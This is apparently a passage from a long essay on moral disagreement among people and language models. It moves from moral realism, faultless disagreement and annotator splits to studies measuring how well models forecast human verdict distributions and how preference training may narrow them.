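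These replies work only if the disagreement would entirely or mostly disappear among people who knew the facts, reasoned well and weren't biased. In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias offered a possible counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attributed this to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South were descended from herders, for whom a reputation for violence helped deter cattle thieves. Doris and Plakias argued that neither ignorance nor any obvious bias explains the difference in attitudes, so it might persist under ideal conditions.

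Doris and his co-authors acknowledge that this is tentative. Brink can still reply that the evidence doesn't show what Southerners and Northerners would think after reflecting systematically on their views. It is also unclear who could meet that standard. Some writers look to professional philosophers, who have had the most time to reflect and still disagree, but philosophers also disagree about what counts as proper reflection.

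The argument that persistent disagreement rules out moral facts may also undermine itself. Philosophers disagree persistently about whether moral realism is true. If persistent disagreement showed that a question has no true answer, then the claim that there are no moral facts wouldn't be true either.

### What annotation data could add

Annotators make their judgments in conditions that are far from ideal. A typical worker reads a short story with important facts missing and answers within a minute or two, so a six-to-four split about Dana is unsurprising on any theory of moral truth. Tom and Omar are better placed after the tests in the previous section, but neither has worked out a consistent view of promises that covers every case.

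The data could still help to test the realists' explanations. If researchers supplied the missing facts and most of the disagreement disappeared across thousands of items, Boyd's reply would look stronger. To test whether self-interest explains the disagreement, they could ask annotators whether a guest had ever failed to turn up to their own wedding. Suppose 65% of those who had been let down blame Dana, compared with 55% of everyone else. Self-interest may then have affected some verdicts, but people who had not been let down would still be split 55 to 45. The forum's commenters favour posters of their own gender, but too slightly to explain many even splits.

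Disagreement that survived these tests would still not refute realism, since the remaining annotators might be biased in other ways or might not have reflected enough. The number of contested items also depends on how researchers chose the items. ETHICS left out divisive topics, while the forum attracts people who are already in a dispute.

Agreement in a dataset is no better evidence for moral realism than disagreement is against it. "I spent my bonus on a holiday instead of giving it to famine relief" would probably pass the ETHICS filter as "not clearly wrong". If Singer and Unger are right, that label is false, and nearly everyone would choose it because the alternative would require them to give up so much.

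### Can Tom and Omar both be right?

People who want to keep both verdicts sometimes say that neither side is mistaken. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the paintings well, and it seems that neither would improve her beliefs by changing her mind.

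A short proof appears to show that this is impossible. Applied to the wedding, it runs as follows:

1. Omar believes that Dana was wrong, and Tom believes that she wasn't.
2. Suppose she was wrong. Then Tom believes something untrue.
3. Suppose she wasn't. Then Omar believes something untrue.
4. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
5. So either Tom or Omar has made a mistake.

Some relativists avoid the conclusion by denying step 1. They say Omar means "Dana was wrong by my standards" and Tom means "Dana wasn't wrong by mine". Both claims can be true, but then the two men aren't contradicting each other. Kölbel objects that this changes the subject. It also makes it hard to describe a change of mind. Suppose Omar comes to agree with Tom and says he used to be mistaken about Dana. If his earlier belief was only about the standards he held then, that belief was true.

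Kölbel changes step 4 instead. In his version of relativism, Tom and Omar disagree about the same claim, but that claim can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's. A mistake is a belief that is untrue from the believer's own perspective, so the two men can disagree without either being mistaken. People can still make mistakes on this view. Someone who prefers one actress's looks because he has forgotten what the other looks like is mistaken, much like an annotator who misread the story.

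Kölbel lists moral value as a candidate for faultless disagreement, but he argues mainly from matters of taste, where he thinks the intuition is strongest. He also accepts that treating disagreements as faultless has a drawback. People who assume that one side must be mistaken have a reason to compare evidence and arguments, and Tom and Omar might learn something from doing so.

Realists can accept a weaker version of faultless disagreement, in which both people reasoned without fault but one of them reached a false conclusion. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that realism can accommodate such cases if "faultless" describes how people form their beliefs. Kölbel asks how one of them could end up with a false belief if both had all the relevant evidence and handled it perfectly. His objection is weaker for annotators, who rarely have all the evidence.

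Moral indeterminacy is the separate idea that some moral questions have no definite answer, perhaps because "wrong" is vague, as "bald" is, or because the importance of a promise and that of a career can't be measured on the same scale. A realist can accept this about Dana's case and still hold that kicking a dog is objectively wrong.

| View of Dana's case | Do Tom and Omar disagree? | Who is mistaken? |
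|---|---|---|
| There is one objective answer | Yes | Exactly one of them |
| Each is talking about his own standards | No | Neither, if each applies his standards correctly |
| Truth depends on a person's perspective (Kölbel) | Yes | Neither, if each is right from his own perspective |
| There is no definite answer | Yes | Both, if each claims a definite answer |

The last row is the basis of an objection from Enoch, who argues that indeterminacy makes both sides wrong, even though it may sound like a way to spare them. He adds that if it explained most moral disagreement, few definite moral truths would be left for realists to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related worry that thoughtful people should notice when a question has no definite answer and decline to take sides.

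If annotators must choose between two labels, someone who thinks Dana's case has no definite answer will seem to hold a firm opinion. A third option such as "no clear answer" would record that view, at least if the annotator understood the option.

### What do ordinary people think?

It would be useful to know whether annotators themselves think one side of a moral disagreement must be mistaken. Accounts of the commonsense view differ. Sayre-McCord writes that realists see themselves as defending common sense, and LaCroix and Luccioni describe belief in objective values as the commonsense view. Kölbel believes that most people accept faultless disagreement on at least some topics. These claims are compatible if people treat morality differently from taste.

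Moral labels don't show what annotators believe about moral truth, because a realist and a relativist who both blame Dana will click the same button. Researchers would have to ask a separate question, such as "If someone disagrees with you about this, must one of you be mistaken?" The answers could help them interpret a dataset. For example, if Omar thinks he is reporting a fact about Dana and Tom thinks he is stating a personal preference, they haven't answered the same question. But the answers wouldn't show whether realists or relativists are right, since most people could be mistaken about that.

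### A racist verdict

Critics of perspectivism may object that it has to accept every view. Suppose a landlord turns a family away because of their race, and nine of ten annotators judge this wrong. The tenth, Carl, judges that it wasn't wrong. He passes every test for annotation error, and his reason is that races shouldn't mix.

One reply is that researchers can keep a verdict without endorsing it. Those who study attitudes to discrimination need Carl's answer, because deleting it would make racism look rarer than it is. They can keep it in the dataset and still leave Carl off the jury that decides what a model outputs.

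But leaving Carl off requires a reason. Fleisig and colleagues argue that researchers often fail to say how much disagreement they will accept, which makes the limits hard to challenge even when they are plainly unfair. They recommend stating any limits openly and recording why data was discarded. They also cite earlier researchers who included control items on which they were willing to assume that no reasonable person would disagree. The landlord's case could be such an item, but researchers who chose it would be making a moral judgment. They would be excluding Carl because his view is unacceptable, and they should say so instead of calling him unreliable.

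They don't need to be realists to do this. A relativist can condemn Carl's verdict by her own standards, and an expressivist can express disapproval of it. Kölbel holds that anyone who judges the dispute from their own perspective will find at most one side right. None of these theories implies that all views deserve equal weight, which is itself a moral claim.

Some people hesitate to call others mistaken, especially across cultures, because it seems arrogant. Enoch replies that even if saying so is arrogant, it doesn't follow that the others aren't mistaken.

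Majority voting keeps out racist verdicts only if most of the annotators aren't racist. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish two senses of "bias" that researchers often confuse. An annotator whose answers are far from the average is statistically biased, but the average itself may be biased in the sense of being prejudiced.

### Slavery and the majority

Suppose researchers had built a moral dataset in a slave-owning society and recruited only free people, 95% of whom thought slavery permissible. An item on slavery would pass a filter requiring 95% agreement and be labeled "not wrong". Now suppose enslaved people made up 30% of the population, researchers recruited them in proportion, and all of them condemned slavery. About a third of annotators would then answer "wrong". The filter would remove the item and a soft label would show it as contested, but the majority label would still be "not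 wrong".

Most people today want to say that this majority was mistaken about slavery itself, and realists can say so most easily. Enoch thinks it extremely plausible that slavery has always been objectively wrong, whatever the Greeks believed. This reverses step 3 of the original argument. Someone who believes in objective moral facts has a strong reason to distrust majorities, because she thinks they can be wrong about those facts and can't change them by voting.

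A relativist has more difficulty. If "wrong" means "against the standards most people here accept", then the abolitionists were mistaken about slavery until most people agreed with them. She can avoid this by judging the slave owners by her own standards, or by arguing that slavery violated other principles that their society professed. Either way, she can't treat the society's majority verdict as settling whether slavery was wrong.

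Some realists also cite the change in opinion about slavery as evidence for their theory. People once argued fiercely about slavery and now mostly agree that it is wrong, as one might expect if they had gradually discovered a fact. But a follower of Mackie could answer that opinions changed because ways of life did, for example as economies stopped depending on slave labour. A record of verdicts over time would show the same shift under either explanation.

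Keeping the disagreement would at least have preserved the abolitionists' verdicts for later readers, but it wouldn't have shown that the abolitionists were right. In the dataset of free people, they would have appeared as a 5% minority, just like a 5% minority who saw nothing wrong with kicking a dog.

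## Can models predict when people will disagree, and do they?

Researchers can test whether a model predicts disagreement by comparing its forecast with people's answers, without deciding who is right about Dana. They can test whether the model flags the wedding as an item that will divide people, predicts what share will blame Dana (say, 60%), or identifies the competing considerations, such as the promise and the job interview.

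A model can have one of these abilities without the others. If it predicts a 60–40 split for every item, it predicts the wedding split correctly but can't tell that case from kicking a dog. If it predicts that 40% will blame Dana, it correctly flags the item as contested but gets the majority wrong. A chatbot can also describe both sides fluently and still choose the same one every time it is asked for a verdict.

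### Scoring a forecast

One measure of flagging compares the entropy of people's answers with the entropy of the model's output probabilities. Entropy is scaled so that a unanimous item gets 0 and an even split gets 1. The wedding gets 0.97, and an item that splits nine to one gets 0.47. Researchers can rank the items by how much people disagreed and by how uncertain the model was, then use Spearman's correlation to measure how closely the two rankings match.

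To measure how well a model matches the distribution of verdicts, researchers can use the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|

Here *p*(*v*) is the share of people who gave verdict *v*, and *q*(*v*) is the predicted share. Suppose the ten annotators judge Dana with the forum's codes, and a model makes this prediction:

| Verdict | Observed | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
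| YTA (Dana is at fault) | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| ESH (both are at fault) | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| NTA (Priya is at fault) | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

The differences add up to 50 points, and the distance is half of that, 0.25. If researchers merge YTA with ESH, the comparison becomes 60% against 70%, and the distance falls to 0.10. The model looks better because merging the verdicts hides its mistake about Priya.

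To measure how well a model identifies the competing reasons, researchers need a list of reasons to look for, which usually comes from experts or from people's own explanations.

### Flagging contested items

In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) tested whether models are less certain about texts that divide annotators. They used the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, a similar corpus of Reddit posts, and a set of arguments labelled for the human values behind them. The table shows the correlation between human and model entropy for RoBERTa trained in two ways.

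| Dataset | Majority labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 0.155 | 0.253 |
| Reddit posts | 0.291 | 0.407 |
| Tweets | 0.505 | 0.535 |

Soft labels helped on all three datasets, though only slightly on tweets. But on the Reddit posts, models trained on disagreement often stayed uncertain when the annotators agreed.

Some of the correlation may have little to do with morality. Falk and Lapesa found that features of the text, such as its complexity and emotional tone, explained 18% of the variation in disagreement on tweets, 10% on Reddit posts and 3% on arguments. Complexity mattered most. A model could flag some contested items just by detecting that they are hard to read, and some of the disagreement on those items may be annotation error.

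*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of flagging arguments whose underlying values are open to interpretation. The first predicts each annotator's labels and flags the argument if they differ. The second trains a model directly on whether annotators disagreed. On labels from four annotators for eight values, the direct method had F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.80, while predicting each annotator's labels scored 0.25 to 0.36. Random guessing scored 0.51.

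The indirect approach is harder because it depends on several predictions. Suppose four annotators agree on an item, and a model predicts each one's answer correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The model will wrongly flag 59% of such items as contested, because at least one prediction will differ from the others. In the experiment, the models instead missed most of the real disagreements, which suggests that their predictions for different annotators were too similar. The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of direct training, because Homayounirad and colleagues added paraphrases to balance contested and uncontested items only for that approach.

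Those experiments used small models that the researchers trained for the task. Some evidence suggests that general language models can flag contested items without such training. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" and found that they were less certain on questions where three human annotators disagreed. Most models also often gave that answer where an individual annotator had chosen a side. The questions were about legal philosophy, and three annotators are too few to identify contested items reliably. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, three annotators will all agree 28% of the time.

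### Forecasting the split

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tests whether general models match the distribution of human verdicts on dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. Since models may have memorised the threads, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post, then kept the 7.2% of posts that it never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 each. They asked each model about each dilemma as many times as it had human verdicts, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the share among the human verdicts.

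The best individual models differed from people by 23 to 25 percentage points on average. They matched people well on the items people agreed on most, but the gap was about 34 points for OpenAI's models on the items closest to an even split. Even on those items, models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

The dilemmas are spread almost equally over five levels of consensus, from 50–60% to 90–100%. If they are also spread evenly within each level, a program that predicted an even split for every dilemma would be off by about 25 points on average, as would one that always predicted that everyone would share the majority's view. The best models' averages were therefore little or no better than those of either rule.

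Part of the problem is how models generate answers. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so it can hardly represent a split in opinion. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced GPT-4o mini's average gap from 34 to 25 points. Asking models to answer as Reddit users of a given age and gender didn't improve on the best results, but combining answers from different models reduced the gap to 22 points.

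The researchers then tried a remedy they call Dynamic Moral Profiling:

1. Extract the values that people mention when they explain their verdicts, such as honesty or autonomy, and group them into 60 categories.
2. Estimate how often people mention each value for each topic.
3. For each answer the model will give, draw a few values at random according to those frequencies, with a weight for each.
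4. Tell the model to judge the dilemma using those values.

If the first set of values drawn for Dana's case emphasised loyalty and the next emphasised autonomy, the model might blame her and then defend her. Most sets of values would lead to the same verdict on a clear case, such as stealing sweets from a toddler. The method reduced the average gap from 22 to 8 points, and from 31 to 5 on the most contested dilemmas.

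The overall improvement is impressive, but the figure of 5 is surprisingly low. With 32 answers per dilemma, a model whose true rate exactly matched an even split among people would still miss it by about 7 points on average by chance, though contested posts may have had more verdicts than others. The profiles came from comments in the dataset used for the test, so the method needs testing on people whose comments didn't contribute to the profiles.

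This experiment used older models, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better. But the pattern isn't limited to one forum. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models with people on how to allocate scarce kidneys and also found that models can seem to agree with people in clear cases while differing sharply in contested ones.

### Larger models and the Moral Machine

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 self-driving car dilemmas to 75 versions of language models. For each, he calculated the nine average effects that Awad and colleagues had calculated for human visitors, such as the preference for sparing the young, and measured the distance *D* between the two sets of numbers. Larger models were closer to people:

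*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

Here *S* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human averages, so halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, particularly the small ones.

Takemoto describes the Moral Machine as preserving the distribution of people's preferences, but the distance measure compares only averages. Human visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. A model could match that figure by sparing the young in about three quarters of the dilemmas and the old in the rest, giving the same answer each time a question is repeated. Its average would be right even if people disagreed on every one of those dilemmas. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that earlier work by Takemoto found this kind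 of mismatch. The survey describes models' preferences as almost deterministic and human ones as graded.

Larger models aren't always closer to people, even on average. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that more advanced models were further from a representative sample of US adults in the moral concerns they relied on. The two studies used different questions and groups of people, so their findings could both be correct.

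Option labels can also distort the results of tests like these. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to dilemmas can change when researchers relabel "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". If a model's answers blame Dana under one pair of labels and defend her under the other, pooling them produces an even split that has nothing to do with the promise or the interview.

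### Naming the competing reasons

Most tests of moral ability don't assess models' reasons. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgments. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) also criticise tests that identify the morally relevant features for the model, since finding them is part of the task.

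*MoReBench* (2025) scores reasoning instead of verdicts. For 1,000 dilemmas, experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria that describe what good reasoning should include or avoid, each with a weight from −3 to 3. A second expert reviewed each list. For Dana's case, an expert might write:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Notes that Dana had promised to come | +3 |
| Considers how badly she needed the job | +2 |
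| Explains how these two considerations bear on each other | +2 |
| Suggests that she lie to Priya | −3 |

A model satisfies a positive criterion by including what it describes and a negative criterion by avoiding it. A model that mentions the promise and the job without relating them, and doesn't suggest lying, satisfies criteria that total 8 of the 10 points.

Another language model does the grading, and in the main results it graded the reasoning that models produce before their final answer. On average, 14 models from 2025 satisfied 53% of the criteria about identifying relevant considerations, 48% of those about weighing them logically, and 81% of those about avoiding harmful advice. GPT-5 satisfied 56% of the criteria about identifying considerations, Gemini 2.5 Pro 32%, and a large Qwen3 model 69%. These differences are hard to interpret because companies such as OpenAI often release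 only summaries of their models' reasoning, which may leave out considerations, while Qwen3's full reasoning is public.

To check that the criteria don't favour one verdict, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, which isn't a significant difference. Even good expert reasoning therefore scores well below the maximum, so a model that satisfies half the criteria isn't necessarily a poor reasoner.

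But experts can omit reasons that matter to the public. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore has ordinary annotators choose the principles behind their verdicts, and compares the distribution of their choices with that of the models' choices. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, people and models shared nine of their ten most-mentioned values, but the top ten made up 82% of the models' mentions and only 35% of people's. Some of this difference in concentration is expected because each dilemma had comments from many different people but repeated answers from a single model.

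A list of sensible reasons also doesn't show that those reasons affected the answer. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations). They argue that competence is hard to measure partly because a model may imitate reasoning without understanding it, which they call the "facsimile problem".

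They propose testing models on unfamiliar cases while varying both relevant and irrelevant details. The UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, gives the example that lying to a spouse may be acceptable when planning a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. Researchers could test forecasts of disagreement the same way. If Dana had called Priya a week ahead, fewer people would probably blame her, so a good forecast should change. Adding only the colour of the invitations shouldn't change it.

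Haas and colleagues also discuss moral pluralism, the fact that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. According to the UAB Reporter, they suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Such tests would still have to allow for disagreement within each culture, as in the case of Tom and Omar.

### Three ways to represent disagreement

A model that can forecast disagreement still has to give users an answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper that *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* draws on, describe three aims. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective that someone chooses, or match the distribution of answers in a population. For the question "Was Dana wrong?", these aims require different outputs:

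| Aim | Output |
|---|---|
| Present the range | "Some people would blame her for breaking a promise. Others would say the interview mattered more." |
| Adopt a perspective | "Yes" for a user who wants the promise-keepers' view, "no" for one who wants the other camp's |
| Match the distribution | "Yes" in about 60 of 100 conversations, "no" in about 40 |

The answers in the last row may be useful for simulating a survey, but each user hears only one side and can't tell that another user heard the other. The balanced answer in the first row is more useful to someone who wants advice, but it contains no verdict for researchers to count. If researchers forced the model to choose between "yes" and "no", it might choose the same one every time and still be able to describe both sides well.

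The aims also differ in how a model should handle unacceptable views. One of the ten annotators, Carl, defended the landlord who turned a family away because of their race. A model that matches the annotators' distribution should defend the landlord in a tenth of its answers. A model that presents reasonable answers would leave out Carl's view if its designers judged it unreasonable. A model that adopts perspectives would express his view only if a user could choose it.

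Models adopt some perspectives better than others. In a companion test to *MoReBench*, researchers asked models to reason according to one of five ethical theories. Models satisfied about 65% of the criteria for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, 58% for virtue ethics, and 57% for a theory that bases morality on agreements between self-interested people.

### Does preference training narrow the range of answers?

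After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. In a common method, raters compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce replies with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result is:

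π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β)

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability of reply *y* before preference training, π(*y*) is its probability afterwards, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that before preference training the model blames Dana in 60% of its replies, and that 60% of raters prefer a reply that blames her. Under the usual assumption about how preferences relate to rewards, the difference in reward between the two replies is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. After training with β equal to 1, the model will blame her in 69% of its replies. With β equal to 0.1, it will do so in 99%, even though the raters are still split 60 to 40. Preference training doesn't always exaggerate the majority, though. If the model had started from an even split, a β of 1 would have produced 60%, matching the raters.

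In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, models often repeated one verdict on cases that divided people, which fits the idea that training narrows the range of answers. But the experiment didn't compare the same model before and after preference training, so the cause could also be the original text, the prompt or the forced choice between two verdicts. The success of Dynamic Moral Profiling suggests the models could still produce a wider range of answers when a prompt supplied different values.

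Other kinds of training may matter more. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared 60 combinations of models, prompts and reasoning methods on three annotation tasks. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, predicted disagreement less well when they used that reasoning. This is plausible, because such training rewards finding a single correct answer. By contrast, asking preference-trained models to reason step by step improved their predictions, so preference training had evidently not removed all the information needed to predict disagreement.

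The evidence on reasoning is mixed as well. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini matched human distributions slightly better than GPT-4o mini, with gaps of 23 and 24 points compared with 25. Takemoto also found that reasoning brought models closer to people, but he measured average preferences, which can move closer to people's even as a model's answers to each dilemma become more uniform.

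A direct test would be to give one model the same dilemmas before and after preference training and compare both sets of answers with people's. However, a model that has learned only to continue text may not answer the question, which is why Takemoto favoured models with further training. Researchers could avoid the problem by writing each dilemma as an unfinished survey response and comparing the probabilities the model gives to "wrong" and "not wrong" as the next words.
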